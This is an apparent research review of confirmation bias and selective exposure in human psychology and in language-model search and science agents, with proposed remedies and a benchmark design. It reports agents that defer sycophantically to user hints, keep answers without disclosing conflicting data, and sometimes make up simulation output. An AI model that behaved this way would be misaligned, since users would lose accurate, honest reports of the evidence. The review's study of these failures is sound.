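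A more serious limitation is that the agents' politics came from the prompt. A model asked to play a Republican may turn to Republicans because that fits the character, much as people in the abortion experiment gathered material for the side they had to argue. The result shows that a model can act out the human bias, but not that it has the bias by default. A test for a default bias would need advisers who agree or disagree with the opinions the model gives when it has no assigned role.

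### Telling source preference from selective exposure

An agent that favours Reuters equally whatever it believes will search in a skewed way, but it is not showing selective exposure. Source preference and selective exposure are easy to confuse because a preferred outlet may also tend to agree with the agent. If a model's own answers lean left and it trusts left-leaning outlets for their reputation, it will read mostly agreeable articles. Counting agreeing and opposing articles would then show a congeniality bias even if the model's beliefs had no influence on its choices.

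Varying the agent's starting belief while holding the source fixed separates a preference for a source from selective exposure. Suppose a document under the Reuters name says that Corvane wrote the Tannerholt tables. If an agent opens it in 80 of 100 runs whether its starting answer is Corvane or Vantiel, the agent may favour Reuters, but it shows no selective exposure. If the figure falls to 60 when the agent starts with Vantiel, the 20-point drop is selective exposure, because the document and its source stayed the same.

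Iyengar and Hahn made a similar comparison between people and found that the appeal of the Fox logo depended on the reader's politics. Khan et al. and Song et al. varied the source but not the agent's beliefs, so their results show only that agents prefer some sources to others. In the experiment by Borah et al., the agent's choice of adviser followed its politics, but those politics were part of a role the agent was playing.

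Xiao and Yu's paired runs come closest to the right test for agents, because the runs in each pair differed only in the user's hint. The hint made Qwen3-Next leave more counter-evidence unopened. A fixed preference for certain sources cannot explain that effect, although ending the search early could.

Another test could show whether agents, like people, come to trust sources that agree with them. Researchers could invent an outlet, show the agent its position on one question, and then offer the agent the outlet's article on an unrelated question under a neutral title. If the agent opens that article more often when the outlet's position on the first question matched the agent's own answer, it is treating agreement as a sign of reliability. The outlet must be invented because a model may already trust or distrust a real one.

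## Contrary evidence that is read but not used

An agent that finds and opens counter-evidence can still ignore it, as GLM-5 sometimes did after a wrong hint. Fan and colleagues' agents also often neglected good evidence that their searches had returned. The losses in a search therefore continue after the agent opens a document:

share of runs in which counter-evidence affects the answer = share that open it × share of those that use it

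It is harder to measure whether an agent used a document than whether it opened it. A log records which documents the agent read, but not how it used them. An answer that barely changes doesn't prove that the agent ignored a document, because a weak document should change a well-founded answer very little.

### The death-penalty experiment

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 Stanford students, half of them firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Every student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. They saw each study's result first, then its methods and some criticisms of them. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing, a pattern psychologists call biased assimilation. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the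 pro-deterrence study 3.2 points more convincing than the other, while opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing.

Students who supported the death penalty also reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to it, and opponents 1.7 points less favourable. The same evidence seemed to have pushed them further apart, an effect known as attitude polarisation. But after reading only a study's result, both groups reported moving towards that result. They split clearly after reading the methods and criticisms, which gave each side reasons to dismiss the study it disliked.

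People seem to work at finding reasons to dismiss evidence against their beliefs. Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker.

### Whether attitudes polarise

Biased assimilation has held up better than polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found both, but the polarisation was in the attitude changes people reported. According to *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024), it did not appear when researchers measured people's actual attitudes. Kuhn and Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that real polarisation is infrequent, and that some apparent cases are neutral people forming a view for the first time.

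The 1979 experiment also gave everyone the same mixture of evidence, so it had no comparison group. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, added one by randomly assigning people to read two studies that were favourable, unfavourable, inconclusive or a combination. The experiment had 686 participants, according to the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Compared with two unfavourable studies, two favourable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents. But people who read one study for each side still rated the opposing one as less convincing and said their views had become more extreme.

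Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can hide a few people whose views moved against the evidence. The issues they studied may also not have mattered enough to participants. Velez and Liu therefore asked people for their most deeply held positions and had a language model, GPT-3, write arguments against those positions. Calm arguments did not polarise people, and sometimes made them more moderate. Only hostile, insulting arguments made their attitudes more extreme.

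So people can think poorly of contrary evidence and still learn from it, which is also what Bayes' rule recommends. In the earlier example, a reader who was 80 per cent sure of a claim had good reason to lose some trust in a source that rejected it. But the reader should also become less sure of the claim. If the source is equally likely to be right nine times in ten or no better than a coin toss, it rejects a true claim with probability 0.30 and a false one with probability 0.70, so the new belief is

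(0.8 × 0.30) / (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70) ≈ 63%

If a second, independent source of the same kind then endorses the claim, the reader's belief returns to 80 per cent. Mixed evidence does not polarise anyone in this simple case, but it can when two people disagree about how likely a finding would be if the claim were true. *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) uses a formal model to work out when biased assimilation and polarisation are compatible with Bayes' rule. Rating contrary evidence harshly is therefore a weak sign of irrationality, and a belief that does not change at all is a stronger one.

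### How often scientific agents ignore their results

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran scientific agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as simulating a material. In others, the agent had to discover something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a solution or how resistors were connected. The researchers report that agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of traces (records of single runs) and revised a belief after a refutation in 26 per cent.

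Those two figures come from a sample of 626 traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on, then drew links between them, for instance from a test result to the judgement it informed. A trace counted as ignoring evidence if it contained at least one result that the agent collected but never used. In one example, an agent trying to identify a molecule requested a list of possible structures and received 20, including the right one. It wrote that it would focus on part of the list, but then guessed structures one by one without using the list to narrow its guesses.

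The 68 per cent is the share of traces with any unused evidence, so agents may still have used most of what they found. If an agent collected 20 results and had a 95 per cent chance of using each one, 64 per cent of its traces would still contain an unused result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest of the three models, and it may look worst on this measure because it made the most tool calls.

| Share of traces containing (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
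|---|---|---|---|
| A result the agent never used | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| A belief revised after a refutation | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |

(The appendix's text gives much lower revision rates for Sonnet and GPT-4o, 4 and 1 per cent, but the rates in the table fit the overall 26 per cent.)

The coding also probably overstates neglect. The scheme could not link a result directly to the next action, so a result could count as unused when an agent found a file and opened it without comment. That would help explain why the rate of neglect was highest, at 82 per cent, in tasks with a known procedure, and lowest, at 60 per cent, in tasks that required testing hypotheses. The labelling model also received only 20 messages at a time, so it could miss that an agent used evidence much later. Human experts agreed with 95.7 per cent of its labels, but they checked only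 25 traces.

Most unused results may not have contradicted anything. The last row of the table relates more closely to contrary evidence, and its figures are far below 68 per cent. The 26 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, because it includes traces in which the agent never encountered a refutation and so had nothing to revise.

Ríos-García and colleagues blame the model more than the scaffold, the software that runs the loop around it. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance in whether agents solved their tasks, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5 per cent. These figures don't measure whether agents ignored evidence. The study also compared only two scaffolds, both simple loops, so a scaffold designed to confront the agent with contrary results might matter much more.

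In another of their experiments, which needed no labels, the researchers started agents from a nearly complete record of a failed run and let them continue. In the two chemistry domains that required testing hypotheses, these agents succeeded at most 12 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 80 per cent for agents starting afresh. They seldom recovered from the mistakes they inherited, though in the ion task the failed run may also have used up some of the limited sample.

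### Removing or reversing the evidence

A more direct test is to change the evidence and check whether the answer changes. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence supported a different option. They did not tell the agents about the edits.

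One question was which gene identified endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. When the researchers deleted PECAM1 from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 found that it was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". When they swapped its values with those of another gene, PAX7, Opus still chose PECAM1 in all three runs.

The table gives percentages. The last column counts an answer only if it was correct on the original data, followed the reversed evidence, and either changed when the evidence was removed or came with a statement that the data were inconclusive.

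| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit after evidence removed | Followed reversed evidence | Correct and responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 35 |

The three Claude agents still earned an average of 77 per cent of the benchmark's credit in runs without the evidence. They said in only 35 per cent of these runs that the data could not answer the question, and in 84 per cent of those they gave the original answer anyway.

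This result is a bigger problem for the benchmark than for the agents. The evidence was missing, not contrary, and the agents had to choose one of the options. The hamstring question also asks what a published study used, so PECAM1 is still the right answer regardless of what happened to the file. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the credit fell by more than half.

Reversed evidence is a better test because it points to another answer. The Claude agents switched to that answer in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original in 30 per cent.

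### Whether the agents were right to distrust the data

A biologist who saw PAX7 where PECAM1 should be would suspect a mislabelled file. Suppose the biologist is 99.9 per cent sure that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells, which is odds of 999 to 1. Suppose also that the biologist would be certain to see a file like this if that belief were false, but would have only a 1 in 100 chance of seeing one, through a mix-up, if it were true. Seeing the file then lowers the odds to about 10 to 1, so PECAM1 is still the best answer. The biologist should keep that answer and report that something is wrong with the file.

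Some agents said that the swapped labels looked wrong, but Zhang and Li report that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. The agents still seem to have noticed one, since only 13 per cent of these runs claimed that the data fully supported the answer, compared with 84 per cent of runs that followed the reversal. Keeping the answer may have been reasonable, but the agents should have mentioned the conflict, because otherwise the user has no reason to check the data.

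Zhang and Li also argue that agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67 per cent). Three of the questions weaken this reply because they show no attachment to the original answer. They asked how the mix of cells differed between conditions. The Claude agents always followed the reversal on two of them. On the third, which allows a second defensible analysis, they never followed it, but they never received credit for the original answer either. The four questions about which cell type was most common support the reply better, because the original answer kept 33 per cent of the credit on them.

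The researchers replaced every gene name in ten questions with a code. The agents' accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data barely changed. They followed reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58 per cent. So the agents could read the data, but their prior knowledge had been overriding it. The experiment cannot show that they gave that knowledge too much weight, because the codes also removed any reason to suspect that a file was mislabelled.

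### Weighing evidence when the problem is about probability

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models can update beliefs by Bayes' rule. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model received the starting probability of each class, the exact chances of each experimental result and the results so far, and had to give the new probabilities. Without written reasoning, models' final success was at least 30 per cent below that of an ideal reasoner. With reasoning, recent open models from the Gemma and Qwen families came very close to the exact answers.

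Reasoning helped less in a game of 20 Questions about animals, where the models had to supply the hypotheses and likelihoods themselves. The best model stayed mostly consistent with its own probabilities for up to ten questions. When the protein problems became too complex to solve by hand, models recognised that they needed a simulation, but some made up its output. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

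These results suggest that models may be able to weigh evidence but fail to do so during ordinary research. The comparison is indirect, because the studies tested different models and their tasks differed in more than wording. Filbry and colleagues told the models which hypotheses to consider and how strongly each result counted for or against them, whereas a research agent has to notice that a result matters and then work these things out itself. Some of its failures may come from these harder steps, and skill at the calculation would not prevent those.

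The best evidence that the agents have an ability they don't use comes from the test with coded gene names, where the same agents analysed the same kind of data and followed it. But the models had no remembered answer for either the coded genes or the invented proteins. Repeating the protein test with real proteins and starting probabilities that contradict textbook knowledge would show whether models still calculate correctly when they remember a different answer.

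Models can also give up an answer too easily. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had it, the one with the highest score. After the model chose, the user withdrew that candidate's priority. The models correctly switched 93.1 per cent of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but correctly kept their answer only 46.7 per cent of the time when the original candidate had it. Writing a short explanation before answering raised the second figure to 74.5 per cent, which again suggests that the models were more capable than their immediate answers showed.

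These models dropped a justified answer when the user withdrew one reason for it, while the biology agents often kept an answer after its evidence had disappeared from a file. The models and tasks differed. Park and colleagues also announced the change in the conversation, whereas the biology agents had to discover it in the data and decide that it mattered.

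## Remedies tried on people and on agents

Several of the agents described so far could do better than they usually did. The biology agents mostly followed reversed evidence once the researchers coded the gene names, and the open models kept justified answers more often after writing a short explanation. For decades, psychologists have looked for ways to make people search and judge more fairly, and some of their methods fit in one line of a prompt.

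### Considering the opposite

Charles Lord and Mark Lepper, two of the psychologists behind the death-penalty experiment, later looked for a way to correct the bias it had revealed. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued in *Considering the opposite* that people misjudge evidence because they fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current belief. They ran two experiments with 150 people, one on how people evaluate new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test a guess about someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite, showed others materials that made opposite possibilities easier to notice, and asked a comparison group to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

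Asking people to consider the opposite corrected their bias more than asking them to be fair, and it gave them something definite to do. According to a popular account, *How to get people to overcome their bias*, participants had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if its result had favoured the other side. People who were told only to be fair were as biased as those in the original experiment, perhaps because they already thought they were being fair. Language models may have a similar problem, since Khan and colleagues found that telling them to ignore preconceptions about news outlets made little difference.

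*Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023), a later test, was less encouraging. It was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had results. It compared three methods with no treatment: considering the opposite, teaching people about bias, and a message about social norms. None of them significantly reduced biased assimilation, which the 1984 instruction had corrected. Only the social-norms message reduced selective exposure. So considering the opposite may help people judge evidence, but there is little sign that it changes what they choose to read.

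### Telling agents to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on agents that had received a wrong hint from the user. One was to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. The other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The table gives changes in percentage points, and "opened" again refers to counter-evidence.

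| Model | Accuracy change from the wrong hint | Seek counter-evidence: opened | Seek counter-evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
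| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

Telling Sol to seek counter-evidence undid nearly all the damage from the hint. Sol opened counter-evidence more often, and its accuracy rose by almost exactly the same amount. The same was true of Qwen3-Next. For these models, reading the counter-evidence was usually enough to produce a correct answer. The instruction made counter-evidence part of the agent's task, which fits the finding that people read opposing articles when a task makes those articles useful.

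The instruction to read both sides helped less, probably because it covered only search results the agent had already seen. If every document on the first results page supports Corvane, an agent can comply by opening one of them.

Even the better instruction only brought the search back to its usual level. Counter-evidence appeared in Sol's results in about 74 per cent of runs with the instruction, compared with 75.5 per cent when there was no hint. The remaining cases may be hard because the agent doesn't know the rival's name and so can't search for it.

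GLM-5 is harder to explain. Its accuracy rose by 30 points, more than it had lost to the hint, although it opened counter-evidence in almost the same share of runs. An agent's accuracy depends on both opening and use:

accuracy = o × c₁ + (1 − o) × c₀

Here o is the share of runs in which the agent opens counter-evidence, c₁ is its accuracy in those runs, and c₀ is its accuracy in all other runs. Raising o by 1.5 points can add at most 1.5 points to accuracy, so c₁ or c₀ must have risen substantially.

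GLM-5 may have weighed the documents more carefully, as people did in 1984. It may also have taken the developer's instruction as permission to contradict the user, in which case the instruction reduced sycophancy. Or it may have refused less often, since it had declined to choose an author in about a fifth of runs both with and without the hint. The measure could also have missed a change in reading, because GLM-5 already opened one piece of counter-evidence almost every time it found any, and opening all three firsthand records instead of one would not have changed its score.

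MiniMax opened counter-evidence more often and became less accurate. The wording may be part of the reason, because it tells the agent to look for evidence against its own leading hypothesis rather than the user's guess. An agent that had already switched to Vantiel would then look for evidence against Vantiel, which three documents in the collection provide. Reading both sides also lowered MiniMax's accuracy, so it may simply handle conflicting documents badly.

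Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory, and they compared the instructions only in runs with a wrong hint. When the user's guess is right, the same instruction sends the agent looking for evidence against the truth. Suppose it raises accuracy by 30 points when users are wrong and lowers it by 10 when they are right. If a share w of users are wrong, the instruction helps overall when

30 × w > 10 × (1 − w), that is, when w > 0.25

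The 10 is invented, and a developer would need to measure it before adding the instruction to every search.

### Looking for two rules, or for opposites

Psychologists have developed methods that change how people choose their tests in Wason's number task. In the dual-goal version, which Maggie Gale and Linden Ball have studied, people look for two rules, called DAX and MED. The experimenter answers "DAX" or "MED" to each triple instead of "yes" or "no". MED covers every triple that breaks the DAX rule, so the problem is logically unchanged. But someone who prefers positive tests can now try a triple they expect to be MED, which is also a negative test of their DAX rule. Erika Branchini and colleagues instead trained people to think in opposites.

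Jhaveri and colleagues turned both methods into prompts. To think in opposites, the model had to pick one property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. For example, after 16, 18, 20, it might try decreasing numbers.

They report that the prompts raised success from 42 to 56 per cent on average. Their detailed results show that this average covers only the six configurations that reasoned before answering. Across all eleven, success rose from about 32 to 39 per cent. The table gives the average share of hidden rules found.

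| Prompt | With reasoning (%) | Without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42 | 19 |
| Think in opposites | 55 | 25 |
| Two rules | 57 | 13 |

Without reasoning, the two-rule prompt did more harm than good. Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 33 to 10 per cent, and all its successes with the two-rule prompt were first guesses, made before any test. It had made more correct first guesses with the ordinary prompt, so having to state two rules seems to have interfered with guessing as well as testing.

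More negative tests do not fully explain the gains in the reasoning models. The two-rule prompt raised their average ratio of negative to positive tests from 0.30 to 0.65 and thinking in opposites raised it only to 0.46, yet success rates were nearly the same under both. In QwQ-32B, another model from the Qwen developers, thinking in opposites raised success from 50 to 59 per cent and left the ratio almost unchanged. Reversing a property may have helped the model generate new rules by pointing it to a feature it had not considered. The prompts also made most models write more before each step, which could account for part of the improvement.

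Thinking in opposites also helped with the Blicket test, a causal-learning task that psychologists designed for children. The model places objects on a machine and must work out which ones switch it on and by what rule. Average success rose from 52 to 62 per cent in reasoning models but stayed at about 44 per cent in the others.

### Training people and models

A prompt works only while it is in the context, and people likewise need reminding, but training is meant to leave a lasting habit. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of debiasing training in education, with 10,941 participants. The training had a small average effect in reducing biases (g = 0.26, where g is nearly the same measure as d). According to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain what bias is.

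Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether training carries over to decisions that people don't recognise as tests of bias. They offered business students in Paris a single session with a detective video game. The game led players into biased judgements, explained the bias, gave each player personal feedback and set practice problems. One exercise used Snyder and Swann's task, and taught players to ask questions that could reveal an introvert when they suspected an extravert. In earlier laboratory experiments, playing once had reduced confirmation bias for up to three months.

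Separately, in class, the students solved a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. One graph showed the temperatures at which the engine had failed, and looked inconclusive by itself. Another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Only a student who compared the two would see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

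Of the 108 students who had not yet played the training game, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 who had. Sellier and colleagues say trained students were 29 per cent less likely to race, but by these figures, they were about 19 per cent less likely. The benefit did not clearly fade with time. Among trained students, the share who chose to race was 56.8 per cent for those who had played up to 11 days earlier and 63.2 per cent for those who had played at least six weeks earlier, a difference that could be due to chance.

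Students chose their own training dates, so better decision makers might have signed up earlier. The trained group did score higher on a test of reflective thinking, although the game could have caused that. But the gap between the groups on the case was larger (48.0 against 72.7 per cent) among the 94 students who played within three days of it, and differences between early and late volunteers should matter less in that group.

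A harder problem is that withdrawing was both the correct choice and the cautious one. Trained students were also less confident in their decisions, so the game may have made them more cautious in general. Their written reasons suggest that they examined the case less one-sidedly, but a second case in which racing was the right choice would test this better.

Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on examples of thinking in opposites. They had a model play 1,600 number games with a prompt to think this way, and kept the 72,000 turns in which it reasoned about a test and proposed a triple. They then trained a model to produce the same turns from ordinary instructions. The trained model did about as well without the prompt as the untrained model had done with it. The 8-billion-parameter model improved most when its examples came from the 32-billion-parameter model, nearly tripling its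 success.

The models also improved on the Blicket test, though less than they did with a prompt written for that test. In mathematics, the researchers told the models whenever an answer was wrong and let them retry up to five times. The smaller model's final score rose from 33 to 60 per cent on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 30 to 40 per cent on the harder Beyond AIME. The larger model's gains were small enough to be due to chance.

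These results show some carry-over, but not what caused it. The mathematics test compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so practice in continuing after feedback, on any kind of number game, might have helped as much as thinking in opposites. The test also rewards a model for changing its answer, because the model is told that the answer is wrong before it retries. A search agent gets no such signal. Kumaran and colleagues found that models already overreact to disagreement, so training them to look for alternatives could make them drop correct answers when nobody has told them which are wrong.

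### Changing what the search returns

Leung and Urminsky first tried to get people to correct narrow searches themselves. In a study of 130 people, a second search about caffeine did not weaken the link between initial and final beliefs. The correlation was 0.73 with the second search and 0.58 without it, but the difference is too uncertain to suggest that searching again strengthened the link.

Another approach had more effect. The researchers assigned 431 people to search for either caffeine's benefits or its risks. Before searching, half considered how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite search term. The others answered the same question after rating their beliefs. Among those who answered afterwards, the beliefs of people who searched for benefits and people who searched for risks differed by 1.67 points, compared with 0.87 points among those who answered first. Considering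 the opposite search beforehand therefore removed about half of the effect.

Next, researchers changed the search results without telling people. One custom search engine alternated between results for the person's own query and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". Another mixed evidence for and against the idea that thinking improves with age. Both shifted average beliefs, as did a chatbot instructed to give balanced answers. People found the broader results as useful and relevant as the narrow ones.

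Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the search engine works better than prompting the searcher. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they tested the two approaches in separate studies with different measures. A shift in average belief also shows only that search results affect beliefs, not that people moved closer to the truth or that their prior beliefs lost influence. In the earlier caffeine study, which measured that influence, a broad search term reduced it only slightly.

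The idea should work better for agents than for people, because software can change an agent's search without the agent's cooperation. Whenever the agent's query names a candidate, the software could run a second query without the name and alternate the two sets of results. For a question such as whether caffeine is harmful, it could pair the query with its opposite.

Xiao and Yu report that Luna found far less counter-evidence with the hint than without it, so adding a query without the suggested name could recover much of the difference, although a page of three results leaves little room for results from both queries. GLM-5 found as much either way, so the extra query should help it little.

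### Built-in critics and written records

Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan, and developers can build a similar role into an agent's software. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested one such critic, called Popper. Before the agent submits a hypothesis, Popper runs experiments designed to refute it and reports whether it passed.

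They compared Popper with their own system, EpiCompass, which keeps a written record of the investigation. After every experiment, the software checks each hypothesis against all the results so far and labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The model then assigns a probability to each hypothesis. When it needs a new hypothesis, it proposes four and picks the most promising. It has to review the whole record before giving its final answer.

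The tasks were to discover altered laws of physics and the rate laws of enzyme reactions by running simulated experiments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Physics: plain agent | Physics: Popper | Physics: EpiCompass | Enzymes: plain agent | Enzymes: Popper | Enzymes: EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 53.7 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
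| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7 | 44.2 | 53.0 | 87.7 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 66.5 | 72.1 | 69.1 | 67.9 | 85.2 |

The critic helped some agents and hurt others. It did worst where the agent without it was already right 88 per cent of the time. Criticism could fix only the other 12 per cent of answers, and a faulty test could lead the agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

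The written record helped in every case, but mainly by improving how agents used evidence. In 243 physics runs with Flash-Lite, the agent recognised a conflict but failed to revise its belief in 9.5 per cent of runs, down from 15.7 per cent. Narrow exploration fell only from 16.9 to 14.8 per cent, or from about 41 runs to 36.

Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one after another. Removing the belief updates lowered Flash-Lite's score by 11.1 points on the enzyme tasks and 3.2 on physics. On physics, the score fell most (6.8 points) when they removed the step of proposing and comparing several hypotheses, so much of the benefit there may come from having alternatives to consider.

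Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, use a stricter record. An agent may change a hypothesis's probability only by attaching evidence, and it may call the hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below. They ran this agent and one that planned its work without such a record three times each on a question about crystal structures. The agent without the record spent 83 per cent of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs.

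That contrast is partly built into the measure. Attaching evidence that changed a probability automatically counted as a belief update, while the planning agent had no register in which to make one. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not measure whether the record made conclusions more accurate. The agent also judged the quality of its own evidence, so the record could make a biased judgement look well documented. Across their three research questions, no hypothesis that started above 0.7 was overturned, and they acknowledge that the agent may have chosen these hypotheses well or tested them too gently. The record doesn't show which, but a human reader can use it to check the tests.

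### Matching the remedy to the fault

The evidence supports different remedies at different stages, and each should leave a different trace in the log.

| Stage | Most promising remedy | What should change if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a hypothesis | Propose several rivals, or think in opposites | Number of different answers the agent considers |
| Writing queries | Seek counter-evidence, or add a query without the candidate's name | Share of runs that surface counter-evidence |
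| Choosing results | Seek counter-evidence | Share that open it, among runs that surface it |
| Weighing contents | Record which results support and which conflict with each hypothesis | Accuracy in runs that open counter-evidence |
| Deciding to stop | Review the rivals before the final answer | Searches made after the first supporting document |

The results for Qwen3-Next show why surfacing and opening counter-evidence need separate measures. When the model was told to seek counter-evidence, the share of runs in which its searches surfaced any rose only from 66 to 75.5 per cent, but the share of those runs in which it opened any rose from 39 to about 64 per cent. Most of the improvement came from choosing results differently. When the model had to read both sides, surfacing fell by 8 points and opening rose by 4 points, so someone measuring only opening would miss that the searches had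 become worse.

A developer who measured only exposure would approve the instruction for MiniMax, because it led MiniMax to open more counter-evidence, even though it made MiniMax's answers worse. Measuring only accuracy is also risky. Sol and GLM-5 both improved by 30 points or more, but Sol's improvement depends on the search engine returning counter-evidence when the agent looks for it. If the engine stopped doing so, Sol would probably lose most of its gain, and the developer could not have predicted this from the accuracy score.

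## Building a test of biased search

A full test of biased search follows the agent from its starting belief to its answer. Xiao and Yu's invented worlds are the best starting point because researchers know in advance the right answer and which side each document supports. But the design needs changes before researchers can use it to distinguish a preference for documents that support the agent's belief from sycophancy, reasonable trust or the effects of a keyword search engine.

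### Planting a belief

An agent can't already have a view on who wrote a book that doesn't exist, so researchers can assign it one at random. They should still ask each question without search tools first, to confirm that the agent has no answer of its own. They should do this in a separate conversation, because models tend to keep an answer that is already in their context. A model may also favor one of the invented names, so the program should swap the two candidates' roles in half of the worlds.

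In Xiao and Yu's tests, the user asked the agent to check when giving a hint, but not in the comparison run, where nobody suggested an answer. That request could change the search by itself. A better comparison run would keep the user's doubt and the request to check, and leave out only the suggested answer.

Half of the hints should be correct. If every hint is wrong, the documents that agree with the hint always support the wrong answer, so an agent that prefers those documents for some other feature would appear to have congeniality bias. When the test includes both kinds of hint, an agent with congeniality bias should favour the hinted side whether the hint is correct or wrong.

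The source of the hint should also vary among the user, a third party's note, and the agent's own earlier turn. The wording should stay the same, for example "One guess is Maren Corvane. Guesses like this are right about half the time." This is true, because half of the hints are right. Sycophancy predicts the largest effect when the hint comes from the user, and commitment predicts it when the hint comes from the agent. If the agent adopts whatever its context suggests, the source should make no difference. Stating the same accuracy each time avoids the flaw in Kumaran and colleagues' comparison of owners.

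Writing a guess into the agent's own turn won't work for every model. Fable 5's safety layer filters out invented tool histories, so Xiao and Yu couldn't give it their record of dead-end searches. With such a model, researchers could have the agent choose between the two names and then use its choice as the hint in the other runs. But offering that choice reveals the rival's name, which makes the counter-evidence easier to find, so every run would have to mention both names.

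### Two sides on one page

To measure which documents the agent chooses, the test should always return the same six results for the first search, three for each candidate, in a random order. This recreates the classic article-choice experiment and guarantees that the agent sees both sides. The random order keeps a habit of opening the top result from looking like bias. The number of results should stay fixed because it can change the measured bias. In one of the experiments by Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, d rose from −0.29 with two items on offer to 0.65 with four and 0.85 with ten.

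If researchers match the evidence on the two sides for quality, the question has no right answer. They can instead keep Xiao and Yu's difference between firsthand and later records, but reveal it only in the full text. The titles and extracts would then show which candidate a document supports but not how good the document is, so an agent would have to open documents on both sides to find out which to believe.

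The two sides' wording should be matched too. Xiao and Yu gave Haiku 4.5 pairs of texts from opposite sides and asked which belonged to an unnamed class. In the worlds they used for hints, it sorted the texts consistently 93 per cent of the time, though with the labels reversed. It could do this because they had deliberately given the two sides different vocabularies. This made queries easy to classify, but an agent could prefer one vocabulary for reasons unrelated to the hint. If the wording is well matched, a model should sort the texts at close to chance once the candidates' names are removed.

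### Changing the goal and the reading limit

In most runs, the agent's task should be to find the right answer. In two further runs per world, the agent gets no hint and has to prepare the best case for one candidate or the other, as in Hillis and Crano's experiment.

These runs also check the test itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrows two checks from laboratory measurement. A null test compares two samples of the same unchanged model and should find no difference. A known dose is a change of known strength that the measurement should detect. Kaplan produced the dose by fine-tuning on medical advice and varying the share that was harmful. Here, running the control twice provides the null test, and the arguing task provides the dose. If an agent told to argue for Corvane shows no preference for Corvane's documents, the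 scoring is probably at fault, and a score of zero on other tasks is weak evidence of unbiased search.

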